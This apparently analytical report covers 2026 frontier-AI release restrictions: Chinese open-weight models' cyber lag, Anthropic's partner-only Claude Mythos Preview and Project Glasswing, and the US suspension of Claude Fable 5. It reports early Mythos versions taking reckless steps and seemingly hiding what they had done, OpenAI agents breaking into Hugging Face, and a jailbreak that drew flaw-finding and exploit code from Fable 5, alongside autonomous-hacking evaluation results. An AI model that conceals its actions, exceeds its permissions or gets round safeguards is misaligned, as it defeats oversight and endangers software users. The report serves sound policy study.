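Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts. It says early evidence shows that distillers now collect 90 to 99 percent less data, and that it often bans accounts within two hours of a campaign starting. If so, these defences work far better than the ownership rule did alone. But sources told The Information that the Chinese laboratories then turned to OpenAI, whose defences were looser. A distiller needs only one good model to learn from, so how much leaks depends largely on the least careful company. Anthropic has started to share technical warning signs with other laboratories and cloud providers.

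Measures against distillation also place some burden on other customers. Anthropic tightened its checks on accounts in its programmes for education, security research and start-ups because distillers most often used those programmes to open false accounts. Hiding a model's reasoning also makes it harder for an honest user to see why the model got something wrong.

A developer can go further and keep its best model to itself or offer it only to selected customers. Epoch AI mentions this as one reason distillation may not let poorer laboratories keep up with the leaders. The defence is effective, but the developer gives up most of the revenue.

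### Why Chinese laboratories publish their weights

*Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, starts its account with two shocks in late 2022: the United States restricted China's access to the most powerful chips in October, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November. Chinese laboratories hurried to produce their own language models, and open weights soon became central to that effort.

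Offering a model for free can help a latecomer win users. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), the head of one software company says that open models surged within a few months because the leading closed ones are "too expensive". Mozilla's technology chief says in the same article that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for routine tasks. Foreign customers who don't want to send their data to China can run the models on their own machines. Publishing the weights also helps a laboratory that is short of chips, because other companies can run the model for its users.

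Openness may also help with recruitment. Epoch AI found that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living. A laboratory that can't match those salaries can offer researchers public credit for their work. Sutskever had this attraction in mind when he defended openness at OpenAI in 2016.

A lab that trails the leaders gives up little by publishing its models, as Meta did with its second-best ones, and a free alternative takes some customers from the leaders. DeepSeek's success with R1 in January 2025 persuaded other labs to publish theirs. Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, opened ERNIE 4.5 and cited DeepSeek as a reason. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, doubt that anyone did economically valuable work with R1, but they think Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 can do many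 of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich.

Free models fit both Beijing's policy of spreading AI through industry and Xi's complaint about AI as one country's solo performance. This doesn't show that the government ordered companies to publish their models, and Alibaba's recent behaviour suggests that companies can choose whether to do so.

Alibaba has kept some of its strongest models closed, while Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek were still publishing their main models in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, and Qwen 3.6 Plus, from spring 2026, as available only through an interface. Safety is an unlikely explanation for Alibaba's change, because in April 2026 Moonshot let anyone download Kimi K2.6, which scored slightly higher than Qwen 3.6 Plus on Epoch AI's index. Keeping Qwen 3.6 Plus closed did let Alibaba charge for access without competition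 from other hosts.

### How far behind the open models are

In May 2026, Epoch AI measured the gap between open and closed models with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it found the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open model. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It counted a closed model as not clearly better if the open model scored higher in at least 5 percent of the samples.

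The average lag was four months by a generous test, and six months if the open model must have the higher score outright. By the stricter test, Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6, had passed GPT-5 (150.0) but not Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which was then five months old.

Epoch AI thinks its figure may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers train harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though poor hosting of open models may exaggerate the private results. The index also leaves out closed models that companies haven't released widely enough for outsiders to test, so the more companies restrict their best models, the less the index shows of the real frontier. Interconnects, a newsletter on open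 models, adds that such comparisons test models in simple set-ups instead of the coding tools people use them in.

Hacking ability matters most for the restrictions of 2026. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a Claude model released five months before it.

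AISI also tested whether models could attack a simulated company network on their own, a 32-step task that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It considered the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks, and because a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it may have underestimated them slightly.

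In October, Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber skills. The gap may have stopped narrowing, but it's hard to be sure because the two organisations use different tests.

How far Kimi K3 trails the best American models depends on the measure. Axios notes that in May Amodei put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, and that ten weeks later Moonshot released K3, which rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks. But those benchmarks didn't test hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British institute and its American counterpart, found that K3 never took full control of its target in 41 tasks based on flaws in the Chrome browser's code. The strongest models did so in 20 of the 41 on average. On the simulated network, K3 completed an average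 of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

### How long a restriction can protect anything

The simplest way to estimate when a free equivalent will appear is to add the lag to the date of the restriction. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, so with a lag of four to seven months, an equivalent would appear between August and November of that year. After that, a criminal could download a model with similar hacking skills, and the restriction would protect only Anthropic's business.

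AISI warned that its results don't predict this. Mythos Preview was one of the largest jumps AISI had seen, and GLM-5.2 had only caught up with models from before that jump. A restricted model may also be harder to catch up with because distillers can't train on its outputs. The four-month average comes mostly from models that anyone could pay to use, so a model available only to a few partners might keep its lead longer.

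How much longer is unclear, because rivals don't need access to learn that something is possible. Several laboratories produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, although OpenAI hid how it worked. Epoch AI also cites academics who, with little public information, came close to reproducing DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold 2 within seven months. A competitor's closed model can also make a restriction useless, and the leading American companies usually trail one another by less than open developers trail them.

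A model that lags behind the leading ones can also be dangerous. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. If one in ten is its true success rate, someone who attacks ten networks like that one has about a 65 percent chance of breaking into at least one. AISI estimated that a full attempt cost only about $85 with the Claude models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

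Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argued in June that open models had already made the restriction pointless. Tests of Kimi K3 a month later suggest this was premature. Even a half-year delay helps if defenders use it well, and AISI describes the lag as time for them to prepare.

Suppose a free equivalent arrives six months after a restricted model. A partner uses the restricted model to find a flaw in the first month, and the software's maker publishes a repair in the third. A hospital that takes two months to install the repair has it in place a month before the free model arrives, but one that takes five months is exposed to attackers using the free model for two months.

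Even that may be optimistic, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in late October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. Users are exposed to such attacks from the time a fix is published until they install it, and restricting a stronger model does not shorten that period.

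Open models can help defenders too. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against OpenAI's agents when they broke into its systems in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A critic in the same article replied that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, but a hospital can't. How much a few months' delay helps therefore depends on the danger. It may be enough time to repair widely used software, but probably not to develop and distribute a vaccine against a new pathogen.

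## Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026: a model for selected partners only

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to sell to the public. The model was much better than earlier Claude models at turning software flaws into working attacks. Anthropic gave it only to organisations that would use it for defence, hoping they could repair important software before attackers had anything as good.

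### From training to a closed release

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes how the company reached the decision. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable in general. Anthropic worried that the model might damage internal systems, so for the first time it held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. An early version passed, and staff began using it on 24 February, but early versions occasionally took reckless steps to finish a task, and in a few cases seemed to hide what they had done.

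In testing, the model found and exploited zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic gave these skills as its main reason for not releasing the model generally. Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview could find complex flaws, but that they were most concerned by its ability to turn flaws into the parts of an attack and join those parts into a complete one.

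The restriction applied only to customers. Anthropic's own staff had been using the model for six weeks by the launch. A company that withholds a model loses sales but can still use it to help build the next one. In a survey, technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that its research as a whole was moving less than twice as fast, partly because testing new ideas also takes computing power. It concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, but it was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model.

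### The terms of Project Glasswing

Anthropic called the partner programme Project Glasswing. It named 11 outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access.

In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model. After that, partners would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software and promised a public report within 90 days.

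The partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic monitored their requests for signs of misuse but did not block any automatically, because a defender who wants to know whether a flaw is serious may need to build an attack on it.

Keeping rivals from studying the model was probably not Anthropic's main motive. If it had been, Anthropic would hardly have started with Google, which competes with it at the frontier, and Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, even with a contract limiting what they could do. Anthropic also published the model's record test scores, which showed every competitor what was now possible. It had held back the first Claude in 2022 to avoid speeding up the race, but that concern can't have weighed much here.

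Anthropic did frame AI as a race in what it told governments. It wrote on the launch page that the model's abilities were another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI. It also wrote that it had been discussing the model with American officials.

### Why Anthropic's safety policy did not require the restriction

Anthropic judged in the system card that catastrophic risks were still low. It also wrote in a footnote that its decision to withhold the model did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for managing such risks. Both statements seem to conflict with the idea that the model was too dangerous to release.

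The first statement depends on what Anthropic means by "catastrophic". In the policy, the word refers to threats to human existence or to the basic stability of the world. Anthropic thought the risk that the model would help someone create a new kind of biological or chemical weapon would stay low even after a general release. It put the risk from the model acting against its makers' wishes at very low, though higher than for earlier models. A wave of break-ins at hospitals and banks would be terrible without being catastrophic in this sense. (For legal purposes Anthropic uses a much lower bar, which includes a single incident that costs $1 billion, and a large hacking campaign could plausibly reach that.)

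The second statement follows from how Anthropic had just rewritten the policy. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February, the day staff started using the model. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the new version does not mention cyber operations. Earlier versions had listed hacking only as an ability under assessment, so it never had a formal threshold.

The rewrite also changed what Anthropic promises to do when its rivals are less careful. Anthropic removed its earlier description of the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, which had implied that it would pause if necessary. In the new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its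 ability to do safety research. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, but it only recommends that the industry protect model weights from theft by the most capable governments. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic will adopt stronger measures of this kind if other companies do too, or if it has a clear lead.

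How much this changed is debatable. The old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had made a binding promise to pause. Williams and Freund prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would not have kept, but they think dropping the promise makes the release of an unacceptably risky model more likely.

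Six weeks after it dropped its promise to pause development, Anthropic withheld its best model even though no rival did the same. The two decisions are compatible because a pause would have lost Anthropic its place in the race, whereas withholding Mythos Preview lost it some sales but didn't slow its research. Both also rest on the belief that rivals will soon build equally capable systems. If they do, a pause by one company prevents little, but a few months of early access may help defenders a lot.

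The policy did not require Anthropic to restrict the model, so it did not specify when the restriction should end. Outsiders had no published test result or threshold against which to check the decision.

### The evidence that the model was dangerous

Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found a number of flaws in Mozilla's web browser, Firefox 147, and Mozilla then repaired them. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to turn those flaws into working attacks, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. According to a website called Mythos, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same comparison.

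Anthropic later turned this into a formal test. It gave each model five attempts starting from each of 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found. A model got full marks for running its own code and using it to copy a secret, and half marks for partial control. Mythos Preview did far better than Opus 4.6, but nearly all its successes relied on the same two flaws, so its total score reflects how reliably it could attack more than how many ways it could do so. It still scored higher than Opus 4.6 when Anthropic removed those two flaws. Altogether, it could use four different flaws, compared with one for Opus 4.6.

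The test was also easier than attacking a real browser because Anthropic used only the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, without the sandbox that normally stops an attack from spreading to the rest of the computer. In a separate test by outside experts, the model could not find a new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently on the same 32-step simulated company network it later used for the open Chinese models. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. It also solved 73 percent of AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles. No model had solved any puzzles at that level before April 2025.

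The simulated network had no staff watching for intruders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the model. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against good defences. The model also failed to complete an attack on a second network, which represented an industrial site.

In May AISI tested a newer version, which finished the company network test in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the company network test in three of ten, matching the first Mythos result from about a month earlier. Ten attempts are too few to compare the models precisely, since three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent.

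Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives a steadier measure by combining about 15 hacking tests, most of which measure skill at building attacks. The version of Mythos Preview that partners received was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend. Epoch AI explains that some people found the two models equal because they looked at an early version of Mythos Preview, or at tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

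### Whether small open models can do the same

AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, made the best-known case against the restriction. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, reported that small, cheap open models recovered much of the same analysis when AISLE gave them the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. All eight models it tried detected a serious flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including one with only 3.6 billion active parameters that cost 11 cents per million tokens.

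But AISLE had told the models where to look, whereas Mythos Preview had to search whole programs. AISLE had "isolated the relevant code", according to a passage quoted in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, a discussion on LessWrong. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the models received hints and a description of the kind of flaw to look for.

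The small models also raised many false alarms. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion counted 18 correct detections in 18 tests on flawed code, but 12 false alarms in 18 tests on sound code. At that rate, if a program had 10,000 sections and one was flawed, the models would flag the flaw along with more than 6,600 false alarms, and a person would have to check them all.

AISLE responded to this sort of criticism in *System Over Model*, which describes building small models into a complete scanner and testing whether it would flag flawed code but not repaired code. AISLE found some of the small open models surprisingly good at both. Fort claims that the surrounding system matters more than the model, and he later noted that AISLE and Anthropic had each received credit for three publicly listed flaws in the same FreeBSD release cycle. He has a product to sell, but anyone can check the listings.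 flyingpenguin (2026), a sceptical security blog, cites the researcher Provos, who reproduced one of Anthropic's findings and found new zero-days with older Claude models and an open Chinese one.

Results from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, also support the sceptics. Its developers had already checked the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview reported five problems, one of which was a real but minor security flaw. The lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that the model was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

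Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in building attacks, but that its advantage in finding flaws was uncertain. The number of publicly recorded serious flaws at 21 large organisations was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May, but those organisations had also suddenly begun spending far more on finding flaws. Older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The new model's advantage may lie more in raising fewer false alarms and better identifying which flaws matter.

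The sceptics are therefore probably right that attackers could already find many flaws without Mythos Preview. But an attacker also has to turn a flaw into a working attack, and AISLE's first test provided little evidence about that step. The restriction makes most sense as a way to delay attackers from gaining this second skill.

### How much a head start is worth

Anthropic argued for restricting the model because other developers would soon have similar ones, and some might release them without safeguards. The same skills help attackers and defenders, so whoever gets them first has an advantage. If the organisations behind the most widely used software get them first, they can repair flaws before attackers find them.

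This can work well when a company controls its own code. An update from May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Palo Alto Networks included more than five times as many fixes as usual in one release. Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, but Anthropic did not report the total number that the partners had fixed.

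Open-source software was much slower to improve. Volunteers maintain a lot of it, and many of them were already struggling with a flood of worthless AI-written reports. Some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly so that they had time to design repairs. Alan Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the company's public count in May for a security mailing list, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated it:

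| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to have a repair | 97 | 629 |
| Share with a known repair | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known repair | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The repaired share doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known repair tripled. In May, Anthropic could fairly explain the unrepaired flaws by saying that most of its reports were recent, since maintainers usually get 90 days before anyone publishes the details. By November, that explained less of the backlog. Even if all 629 repairs had been for flaws reported by 22 May, they would account for under 40 percent of those flaws.

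These figures probably make the programme look somewhat worse than it was. Some maintainers publish repairs without announcing them, and Anthropic may miss those. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so some of them may describe flaws that don't exist. On the other hand, the November figures include flaws that other Claude models found, and a published repair only protects people who have installed it.

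Anthropic also had a large backlog. By November its models had flagged almost 38,000 possible flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed about 6,400 of them. While a flaw waits for review, somebody else can find it. Patrick Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 18 cases in which maintainers had repaired a flaw before Anthropic told them about it. Those cases were harmless, but if other people can find the same flaws independently, attackers can too.

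Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws. About five months into the project, he compared Claude's severity ratings with the maintainers' ratings of the same flaws. Claude had rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers had rated only 51.3 percent that way. Anthropic's headline totals for serious flaws are therefore probably too high where they rely on Claude's ratings.

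The choice of partners also limited the benefit. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, describes Glasswing as a programme for a few major technology companies. Starting with such companies makes sense because one repair to Windows or Firefox can protect hundreds of millions of people. But these companies already had the best security teams, and a water company that runs specialised old software gains little from a safer browser.

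In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It chose them for the harm that an attack on their software could do. For most of them, it estimated that an attack would affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic acknowledged in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools eventually. A short list of partners can't meet that need, but access becomes harder to control as the list grows. SingerLewak's *Anthropic’s Mythos Preview* (2026) mentions a report from April, when the list was still short, that someone had gained unauthorised access to the model through an outside supplier.

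Nobody knows exactly how long the head start lasted. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months. Epoch AI estimates a seven-month lead over the trend, which would end around November 2026, with a range from July 2026 to May 2027. A rival that moves faster than the trend could end it sooner. In seven months the largest partners could fix a great deal of their own software, but most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported still had no known fix.

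The head start was still useful, because without it maintainers would have faced the same backlog while attackers had the same tools. But there were too few people to check and repair flaws, and giving more companies a better way to find flaws does little about that shortage. Anthropic reached the same view and said in June that it would shift its support towards repairs. By then, many partners were using the model to write fixes.

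### Publicity and scarce computing power

Critics said Anthropic was advertising the model by calling it too dangerous to release, a charge OpenAI had also faced over GPT-2. flyingpenguin advised company boards not to pay Anthropic a premium for the model's security skills until someone had independently verified them. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) thought it suspicious that the project had found so many flaws but repaired almost none, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving them the details.

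Anthropic had a reason to withhold the details, because describing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. It published a cryptographic hash for each finding instead. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and anyone who later sees the text can check that it matches. A match proves that Anthropic had written the finding down by the time it published the hash, but not that the flaw is real or serious. Garrity checked the published records and found that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 repaired flaws, while its detailed list showed 202.

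The restriction certainly brought Anthropic attention, and the company did not play down its warnings. The first warning became public by accident. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that a badly configured website leaked a draft announcement in which Anthropic warned of models that would far outpace defenders. The leak suggests that the company had planned to present the model this way, but a company would write the same draft whether it was sincere or not.

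The evidence of danger is much stronger for Mythos Preview than it was for GPT-2. In February 2019 OpenAI had little more than samples of text, whereas AISI published its own measurements of Mythos Preview within weeks, and Mozilla could count the fixes to its own browser. Anthropic also turned away customers who would have paid for a model that led on ordinary programming tests. So the restriction was not just publicity, though Anthropic seems to have overstated how serious many of the flaws were, and perhaps how much the model had improved at finding them.

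A shortage of computing power is harder to rule out. Mythos Preview was expensive to use, and if Anthropic couldn't serve millions of people with it, it would have had to limit access somehow. Giving away up to $100 million of use doesn't disprove this, because about 50 organisations need far less capacity than the general public. But a shortage doesn't explain why Anthropic restricted partners to cybersecurity work or chose them by the importance of their software. A company short of chips could have raised the price or set quotas, and it would have earned more by selling to whoever paid best. The shortage may have made the restriction easier to accept without being the reason for it.

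### Mythos 5 for partners and Fable 5 for the public

Anthropic said at the launch that it eventually wanted everyone to be able to use models of this strength safely, once it could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to test new safeguards first on a less capable Opus model, where a failure would do less harm.

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic split its next release in two, with Claude Mythos 5 for selected partners and Claude Fable 5, which had added safeguards, for the public. This let Anthropic sell a frontier model widely while still restricting access to the hacking skills, which it could not do while it withheld Mythos Preview from the public.

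Anthropic had described in April how it intended to limit such a public model. It would block requests with almost no innocent use, such as writing a computer worm. It would also usually block requests that have some honest uses but could do great harm, such as building an attack on a known flaw. It announced no block on looking for flaws, which defenders do all the time. Security professionals whose work was hindered by the safeguards could apply for an exemption through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program.

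A week before the split, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards good enough to release Mythos-level abilities to everyone. The safeguards may have been nearly finished by then, but part of the difficulty Anthropic described was making them precise. A filter that refuses almost anything to do with attacks is fairly easy to build, but it hinders honest security work. A company that is willing to refuse some honest users and send them to a verification programme can release a model sooner than one that has to tell defenders from attackers perfectly. Either way, the safety of a public version depends on users not finding a way around the filters, a risk Anthropic did not face with a model it kept from the public.

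Mythos 5 was only a modest improvement for the partners. In one test of complete simulated attacks, Epoch AI lists success rates of 36.7 percent for Mythos 5, 29.2 percent for Mythos Preview and 16.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, which was on general sale. Fable 5 was a bigger change for everyone else, but the US government soon intervened, which led to its suspension.

In October Anthropic replaced the single list of partners with three tiers of access for security professionals, each with fewer blocks than the public gets. Glasswing's members moved to the Specialized Access tier, and professionals outside the programme could now apply for the tier that suited their work.

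## Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, June 2026: the US government limits two releases

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 generally available, the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using it, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone. Two weeks later, at the White House's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a short list of customers. In earlier cases the companies had decided for themselves who could use their models, but here officials made or at least influenced the decision, and they treated the models as a matter of national security.

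### An executive order without licences

The Trump administration at first opposed such controls. On its first day it cancelled a Biden-era requirement for AI companies to submit safety tests to the government (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026). Claude Mythos Preview changed some minds in Washington. Trump planned to sign an order on advanced AI on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks, by then his former adviser, raised concerns. He signed a version on 2 June. The lobbying firm BGR calls it scaled back (*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026), but Lennett describes the two versions as nearly identical (*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026).

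The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up classified tests of models' hacking skill and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the tests to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner got it, and could choose those partners together with officials. Trump added that this part of the order did not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

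Neither the tests nor the framework existed when the two cases arose later that month.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

In a letter that reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on a Friday, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to get a licence before any foreigner used Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the less restricted version for selected partners. The requirement also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reports that Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply.

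Anthropic already refused to serve Chinese-owned companies, which it can identify from documents. But it had no reliable way to check each user's nationality on the spot, and according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. It therefore disabled both models for all customers. Its older models stayed available.

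Lutnick did not explain the danger in his letter. Anthropic later gave the background in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers of computing power, had found a jailbreak, which is a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

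The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Sacks gave the government's version, quoted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). He said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused officials' request to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read and repair some code, which defenders do every day. When the company repeated the work with other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, including GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. All eight models it tried could write the same demonstration.

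These tests are good evidence that Amazon's discovery added little risk. If a Chinese model can do the same work, keeping Fable 5 from China does not prevent it. But the tests don't cover what somebody might discover next. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so only the public version's safeguards keep its users from skills Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell. A week before the launch, Anthropic still thought no developer's safeguards were good enough for this, and it expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities at once. An official who knew this could reasonably take even a minor jailbreak seriously. Anthropic answered that every company's safeguards have this weakness, and that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases if applied generally.

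The order was also poorly matched to the danger. It blocked a foreign hospital's security team but left an American criminal free to use the jailbreak. The Fable 5 jailbreak did not in itself justify restricting Mythos 5, whose vetted users already faced fewer safeguards.

### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately tell a single company that it needs an export licence, effective immediately. BIS had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

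*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second is a rule for exports that might end up with military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. This second ground is narrower than the order, which treated a programmer in Toronto the same as a Chinese intelligence officer. Mayer Brown accepts that the concern about foreign intelligence services had a factual basis but finds no precedent for responding with a worldwide ban.

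A harder legal question is whether a customer who sends a prompt receives an export. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But Fable 5's users receive its answers, not its weights or code. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that members thought BIS lacked the power to control it.

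Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers Commerce's best possible reply, that access amounts to a release because customers can copy a model's abilities through distillation. It finds a close parallel in ordinary software, where the rules on releases to foreigners don't cover finished programs, even though people can sometimes work back to the source code with much effort. Rozenshtein, a law professor, suggests instead that the controlled technology is the model's dangerous output, such as instructions for a cyberattack. But Lutnick's letter named the models and no particular outputs.

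The government's case looks strongest for employees who handle the weights and weak for ordinary customers. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

### The terms of Fable 5's return

On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and the permission covered foreign employees of both the partners and Anthropic. Anthropic described the first of these partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide the next day.

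In return, Anthropic promised to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists these promises from Lutnick's second letter of release. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments. He set no test for either condition and offered no hearing or appeal.

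Anthropic gave more detail about its own commitments. For models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, it would give officials early access to the model and its safeguards for testing before a broad release. It would also notify them of significant jailbreaks and set aside computing power for government research. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests, which blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier would also cause Fable 5 to refuse more harmless requests during routine programming.

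Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for scoring jailbreaks. The scale covers how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's jailbreak would presumably score very low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same things. Anthropic proposed the scale after its own dispute, and the scale predictably favours its side, but an agreed measure would have given both parties a firmer basis for their arguments on 12 June.

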